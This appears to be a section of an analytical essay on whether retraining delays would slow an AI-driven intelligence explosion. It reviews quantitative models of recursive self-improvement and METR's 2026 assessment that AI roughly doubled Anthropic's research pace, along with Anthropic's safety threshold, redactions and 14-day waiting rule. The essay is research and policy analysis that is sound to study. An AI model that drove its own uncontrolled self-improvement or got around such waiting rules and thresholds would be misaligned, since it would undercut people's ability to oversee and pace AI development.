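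Some of this slowdown probably comes from having less compute for research. If research speed is proportional to the number of chips, as it appears to be in the note's figures, giving half of them to training would by itself lengthen the main case from five months to ten. That would explain all of the slowdown with a 30-day run. With a 100-day run, the remaining six months of slowdown would come from the time it takes to retrain.

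Another reason the slowdown is larger than 20 percent is that the spreadsheet starts with long runs. In the five-to-six calculation, the laboratory shortens its runs as progress speeds up, so a 90-day run has shrunk to nine days by the time progress is ten times as fast. In the spreadsheet, progress is already ten times as fast when the laboratory has just finished a 100-day run. This could happen if AI took over research suddenly, before the laboratory had a reason to shorten its runs.

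If automation is gradual, developers have time to adapt. The formula for the longest run worth doing gives a best length of 32 days at ten times today's pace, so a developer that saw the acceleration coming would probably start closer to Davidson's 30-day case.

Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months. It could be faster if training runs have already shortened to a month or less before AI takes over the research, but his main case still takes ten months under that condition, so a faster explosion would also need somewhat stronger feedback. It could also be faster if laboratories find large improvements that don't require retraining from scratch, such as better prompts, better tools, fine-tuning, or ways to run more copies of a model on the same chips. Davidson does not estimate how large these gains could be.

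The spreadsheet may also be too optimistic, because in it the laboratory can apply every discovery to its existing model and keep the benefit of all earlier training. A new network design that required training from scratch would lose that benefit.

### A wider range of assumptions

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated such an explosion many times with different assumptions. Their scenario begins when AI replaces a company's researchers, with the same 900-fold increase in labour used in Forethought's interviews. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.

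What happens next depends on r, which measures the returns to software research. Each doubling of software takes

2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the previous one. Here p is a number below 1 that accounts for the limited benefit of adding more researchers. If r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. At 1.2, the formula implies that software must double more than six times before the pace doubles, even without retraining. They give a probability of about 40 percent that r is below 1, in which case progress slows down after the initial jump, however short the training runs are.

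Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60 percent chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten. In one variant of the model, the company uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs, and the broad conclusion stays the same. Averaged over a year, AI progress could easily be three times as fast as it is now, and perhaps ten times, but not thirty times without a major change in how AI works. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

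### A fixed delay

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) represents the wait as a delay, τ (tau), between an improvement in AI and the resulting increase in research productivity. The delay includes testing and deploying the new model as well as training it. Burtsev uses six months in most of his examples. If a 90-day training run accounted for half of that, halving the run would shorten τ by only a quarter.

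Whether improvements build on one another depends on

R = χa / σ

Here, a is how much a small gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that potential that remains after testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which research gets harder as capability grows. R works like the reproduction number of an infectious disease. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation, and if it is below 1, the effect dies out.

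Imagine two identical laboratories, one of which finds a small extra improvement. If R is above 1, its lead grows at a rate λ (lambda), which satisfies

λ + h = hR · e^(−λτ)

where h is the laboratory's research throughput, or more exactly its speed of progress multiplied by σ. The term e^(−λτ) appears because today's research benefits from the lead as it was a time τ ago, when it was smaller. When throughput is very high, λ is tiny compared with h, and the equation simplifies to 1 = R · e^(−λτ). The growth rate is then

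λ = ln(R) / τ

With R = 2, the lead doubles once per delay. With R = 1.5 and a three-month delay, the rate is 0.405/3 = 0.135 per month, so the lead doubles about every five months. The table applies the full equation to a laboratory with R = 2, starting from a low throughput of h = 1/30 per month:

| Research throughput | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
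| Low | 21 months | 25 months |
| 10 times higher | 2.1 months | 5.5 months |
| 100 times higher | 6 days | 3.3 months |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3 months |

A hundred times the throughput makes the lead grow a hundred times as fast if there is no delay, but only 7.5 times as fast with a three-month delay. The delay hardly matters at low throughput. Burtsev adds that problems with coordination and parallel work could limit throughput before the delay becomes the main constraint.

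In this model, the delay does not affect whether improvements build on one another. At the boundary between growth and decline, λ is zero, so e^(−λτ) equals 1 for any delay, and R must be 1. A laboratory with R = 0.9 would not get an explosion even if it could retrain in a day. In practice, a long delay may lower χ, and therefore R, if new discoveries make some improvements obsolete before the model containing them is ready.

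R also changes over time. As researchers use up the opportunities within one approach to AI, σ rises until R falls below 1. Growth can therefore be very fast for a while and then slow until a new approach opens up more opportunities.

Burtsev's simulations set one threshold for human-level AI and another for far more capable AI. Without feedback, the simulated system takes 72 years to go from the first to the second. With the strongest feedback, it takes 0.45 years, slightly less than the six-month delay in feedback. All the feedback during that time must therefore have come from models that had not yet reached the first threshold. A delay does not guarantee a slow transition, because feedback from earlier models continues to take effect.

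Sharing improvements can also matter more than having a short delay. In one simulation, competing laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years but little exchange of ideas took 6.1 years between the thresholds. Laboratories that shared their improvements took 2.8 years, despite a delay of 0.5 years and less research effort. Burtsev chose the input values to illustrate the model, and most of them have never been measured.

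### Is the feedback strong enough?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, including Trammell, Whitfill and Wu, uses existing data to estimate the strength of the feedback. It gives a condition under which AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or training compute. Burtsev calls this condition closely related to his own, that R must exceed 1. The paper's condition contains no delay, so it concerns whether acceleration sustains itself, not how fast it would be.

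The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. The threshold comes from following an improvement around the loop:

- Suppose a model that is one point better makes AI research 15 percent more productive.
- Algorithms then become about 15 percent more efficient, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year.
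- This adds about one point to the next model, because the index has risen by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute.

Each improvement leads to a larger one if a point raises research productivity by more than 15 percent, and to a smaller one if it raises productivity by less.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 percent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the threshold would have required a gain of more than nine times over the same 16 points.

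According to the paper, the fourfold figure is very likely too high. People's productivity is also only one input to research, which needs compute too. Both points suggest the true gain was below 9 percent. But the 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and according to the paper the gain per point is probably rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold.

The threshold is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites one estimate that the efficiency of the whole development process grows tenfold each year, not threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent. The estimated 9 percent would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. The threshold would be higher if research effort is now growing faster than threefold, which seems likely. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold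 in six months. The paper's figures are therefore a weak basis for ruling out an explosion.

### The slow corporation

There is little direct evidence on how much faster research would go with abundant AI labour. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post written mainly by Greenblatt, approach the question by imagining a company with much less labour than today's. They compare three companies that have the same total amount of compute:

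| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute (H100-years) | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

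AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. SlowCorp is NormalCorp with staff who are 50 times slower, fewer and less talented.

Greenblatt expects SlowCorp to achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp in its year, and guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of the year or less. If slower, fewer and weaker researchers reduce progress tenfold, then faster, more numerous and better ones should increase it by a similar amount. He estimates that AutomatedCorp would make progress about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. Anyone who expects a much smaller speedup has to explain why the speed, number and quality of researchers would matter so much less above NormalCorp's level than below it.

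Greenblatt allows for diminishing returns from a larger staff by giving SlowCorp only five times fewer employees than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp 50 times more. He also considers the objection that companies have already found a good balance between labour and compute, much as a farmer would harvest far less wheat with a hundredth of the usual water but not much more with a hundred times as much. He doubts that AI research works this way, because its compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without either labour or compute becoming useless.

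The argument deliberately leaves out the time that experiments take. Taken literally, it lets AutomatedCorp spend five of its 50 years on a single training run with 50,000 H100s. A real company would have to do the same run in a tenth of a year with 2.5 million H100s, which may not be possible. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore this difference and any trouble SlowCorp has running experiments in parallel. The comparison can therefore support the view that labour can still bring large gains when compute is limited, but it can't show that waiting would not matter. To researchers who think 50 times as fast as people, a 90-day run would seem to last more than 12 years.

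Several commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* distinguished having more compute from training faster. One wrote that ten times as many GPUs generally don't make a training run ten times as fast. Another pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 H100s per researcher but can't complete a normal pretraining run in a week. This commenter argued that today's methods are designed for today's mix of people and chips. If AI companies had always had so little time, pretraining would be far more parallel and might finish in a day. SlowCorp would then do better, which makes the expected gain from automation smaller, though the commenter could not say by how much.

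Another commenter argued, much as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, that the number of near-frontier experiments limits research, and that this number has not grown with compute since 2012. If so, the history of AI gives no reason to expect that a much larger group of researchers could manage with the same number of these experiments.

A reply suggested that automated researchers could aim for a smaller model. If they optimised a training run of 10^25 operations, about a thousandth of the largest they could do, they could run many experiments close to full scale. The reply estimated that the smaller size would set them back a little over four years of algorithmic progress. It would also shorten the wait for retraining. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formulas, a run of that size could finish in about two days on H100s without wasting much of the chips' capacity.

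The commenter who raised the problem agreed that this was plausible, but doubted that researchers could have developed reasoning models or tool use through experiments on models the size of GPT-2.

One participant thought the dispute depended on whether the tree of possible discoveries is deep and narrow or wide. In a deep, narrow tree, a few slow steps delay everything. In a wide one, researchers with enough compute can get around most slow steps.

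### When training runs can't shrink

Davidson's five-to-six calculation requires training runs to get shorter without limit. After ten doublings of the overall pace, a 90-day run would have to finish in about two hours. He warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if laboratories can't divide training among enough chips.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that once chips can no longer share the work efficiently, the shortest possible training run shrinks only with the square root of the compute it uses. Halving the run then takes two software doublings instead of one. This raises Davidson's typical case from six doublings to seven, compared with five without retraining, so the explosion takes 40 percent longer than it would without retraining. In his most aggressive scenario, the count rises from one doubling without retraining to three, so the explosion takes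 three times as long.

A delay with a minimum length, for example because of testing, has a stronger effect. In Burtsev's equation, the pace of research depends on the AI available a time τ earlier, so capability can't become infinite in a finite time the way it does in Davidson's models. It can still grow extremely fast, since each generation may be a much larger improvement than the one before.

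### When research needs large experiments

The models also assume that researchers can find improvements without running long experiments. Davidson halves the research time through better software, which assumes that researchers spend all of that time either thinking or running tests that shorten at the same rate. If each generation of AI needs four intermediate tests in a row, and each takes nine days, the tests add 36 days per generation, however fast the researchers think.

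A laboratory could use software gains to shorten these tests, as it does with training runs. This wouldn't work if the tests had to grow with frontier models, as they do in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly make up for a fixed amount of experiment compute, which leads to faster progress than that version allows.

### When easy improvements run out

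Even with instant retraining, an explosion would end if improvements became too hard to find. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reached its limits, though they admit this range is largely guesswork.

Progress could stall much earlier if AI can improve only some parts of training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a growth spurt. Suppose two processes each use half of the training compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient. By Amdahl's law, training overall becomes only 1.98 times as efficient. Some components also have little room for improvement. Code that already runs at half the hardware's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast.

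Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in running models more efficiently, and less with new network designs. Many improvements that are easy to check also need no retraining. Automated research could therefore progress faster at first than in Davidson's main case, then slow down once further gains depended on new designs and full training runs.

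## Anthropic's measured acceleration, 2025 to 2026

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR measured how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its staff studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

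Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

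### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain than the interval suggests and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The estimate depends on how METR analyses the scores. Bot Mutiny reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable choices, and 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

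The estimated acceleration also depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put it at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher number because it included newer, unreleased models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a more sceptical reading, in which scores jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased models make this reading harder to believe.

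The index mostly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, and scores on many of its benchmarks are close to the maximum. Progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. However, METR notes that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

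METR had considered a large acceleration unlikely, because returns to research diminish and progress depends partly on growing compute. Greenblatt, the slow-corporation argument's main author, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

### How much of it came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This does not by itself rule out a contribution from extra experiment compute. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR's rough guess is that AI now accounts for about 80 percent of it. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

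If AI supplies 80 percent of the increase from the old pace to 1.9 times that pace, Anthropic would progress at 1.18 times the old pace without AI. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6 (1.9 divided by 1.18).

That is already a large effect, given that staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly as an assistant. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life". In Forethought's interviews from early 2024, the lowest forecast was that a 900-fold increase in research labour would roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic seems to have come more than halfway to that doubling with people still directing the work, so the lowest forecast was probably too low.

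### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains in their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

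Waiting for experiments could explain why a 12-fold gain in productivity produced only 1.9 times the progress. Suppose AI made part of the research cycle 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged. Amdahl's law then gives the unchanged share:

f = (1/1.9 − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12) = 0.48

By this calculation, which METR did not make, about 48 percent of the old cycle runs at its old speed, and even infinitely productive staff could raise the pace to only 2.07 times the old one. But the answer changes greatly with either input:

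| True gain in staff productivity | Unchanged share if progress is 1.3 times as fast | If 1.9 times | If 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 times | 75% | 48% | 27% |
| 4 times | 69% | 37% | 11% |
| 2 times | 54% | 5% | impossible |

The 12-fold figure is probably far too high. It comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people are poorly calibrated on such questions. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question behind its earlier fourfold figure and how long people had spent answering it.

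Experiments on productivity have not settled the matter. In the first half of 2025, experienced open-source developers took about 20 percent longer with AI tools than without them (METR 2026). METR began a larger trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If those who benefit most stay away, the trial underestimates the gain. METR also surveyed 349 technical workers about early-2026 tools, and they reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. METR's *Featured Research*, which reports this result, says there are reasons to doubt even this gain. Anthropic's staff have better models, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

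The amount of code gives another estimate. Anthropic reported that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argued that this implies researchers were more than twice as productive. He also considered explanations that would imply a smaller gain. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function, or researchers may be producing code of little value because code has become so easy to produce.

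Kwa guessed that overall research would become twice as fast when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. By Amdahl's law, this implies that 30 percent of the work does not speed up. In that case, staff would need to be only about three times as productive for progress to reach 1.9 times the old pace.

### Other reasons for the gap

The 48 percent figure also depends on the assumption that all of Anthropic's progress comes from research, although some of it comes from growing training compute. If its progress had the same mix as Epoch's figures for the industry, with algorithms becoming 3 times as efficient each year and training compute growing 4.2 times, algorithms would have supplied 43 percent of the old pace on a logarithmic scale. If compute kept growing at the same rate, all of the acceleration came from better algorithms, so algorithmic progress must have become about 3.1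 times as fast. Using 3.1 instead of 1.9 in the formula lowers the unchanged share from 48 to 26 percent. If staff were only about three times as productive, the unchanged share would be zero.

Diminishing returns could produce the same gap without waiting. Researchers who test 12 times as many ideas don't make 12 times as much progress if they test the best ideas first or many of the ideas overlap. If progress grew as research labour to the power 0.26, 12 times the labour would yield 1.9 times the progress.

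Later measurements could help separate these explanations. If staff became 100 times as productive and nothing else changed, progress would reach 3.3 times the old pace under diminishing returns of this kind, but only 2.05 times with 48 percent of the cycle fixed. Progress well above twice the old pace would show that the fixed share is smaller than 48 percent, or that Anthropic has shortened it.

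A shortage of chips would also hold back productive researchers, and the productivity and benchmark figures don't distinguish its effect from that of waiting for experiments to finish.

People may also be slow to check the results. In a two-hour tabletop exercise in March 2026, described in METR's *Notes*, METR's researchers simulated working with AI systems that had a time horizon of about 200 hours. Such a system would succeed at half of the tasks that take a person five working weeks. Someone would still have to check which tasks had succeeded, and if each review took even a day, reviewing would soon fill a researcher's week.

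Part of the gap may be temporary. The 12-fold figure describes people using the newest model in October, while the benchmark figure covers a whole year in which most staff had weaker models. Research from October can raise benchmark scores only after a model that uses it has finished training. If training takes 90 days, the results will appear in early 2027 at the soonest.

### Bottlenecks and three unreleased models

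METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks.

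Even if METR is right, waiting could still limit the pace. A laboratory limited to twice its old pace can keep improving its models for years. METR nevertheless sees a significant risk of further acceleration because it observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns, though it acknowledges that it may have missed an important bottleneck.

The completion dates of Anthropic's unreleased models are weak evidence of how long its training runs take. The Indian Express reports that Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. If Anthropic trained them one after another, the last two probably took only a month or two each. But three overlapping 90-day runs that started in mid-April, early June and early July would also fit these dates. Anthropic could also have built several of the models on the same pretrained base.

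If the runs overlapped this way, Model 4 started training before Model 2 had finished. Model 2 could have helped with the later stages of Model 4's training, but not with the design decisions Anthropic had to make before the run began. Three new models in four months would therefore not amount to three rounds of self-improvement.

### When Anthropic recognised the doubling

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the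 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who led the 2018 work on the critical batch size, replied on the day METR published. His statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying that details of what was driving the acceleration could help other companies go faster, and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

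Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, from the day before, says this model probably does not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the documentation concerns a single model, while the statement to investors concerns the company's research as a whole. Looking ahead also makes sense, because a company that relied only on finished models would notice a faster pace of research months late, after the next training run.

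### Waiting on purpose

At the end of November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. According to the sceptical Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

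Burtsev's model gives a rough idea of the effect. At very high research throughput, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the delay, so adding 14 days to Burtsev's illustrative six-month delay would reduce the growth rate by 7 percent, and adding 60 to 90 days would reduce it by a quarter to a third. The effect would be smaller at lower throughput.

The longer wait could matter more if new models keep arriving every month or two, as they did between July and October. Researchers would then often have a newer model ready before they could use the previous one. They could still work with older models, so research would slow but not stop.

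Anthropic has also delayed its next pretraining run from November to January to strengthen its security and alignment work first. The delay is at least six weeks, or about half the length of a typical frontier run. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can check when pretraining begins. The 14-day rule has a similar weakness, because Anthropic decides which projects count as safety research and are therefore allowed to use the new model immediately.
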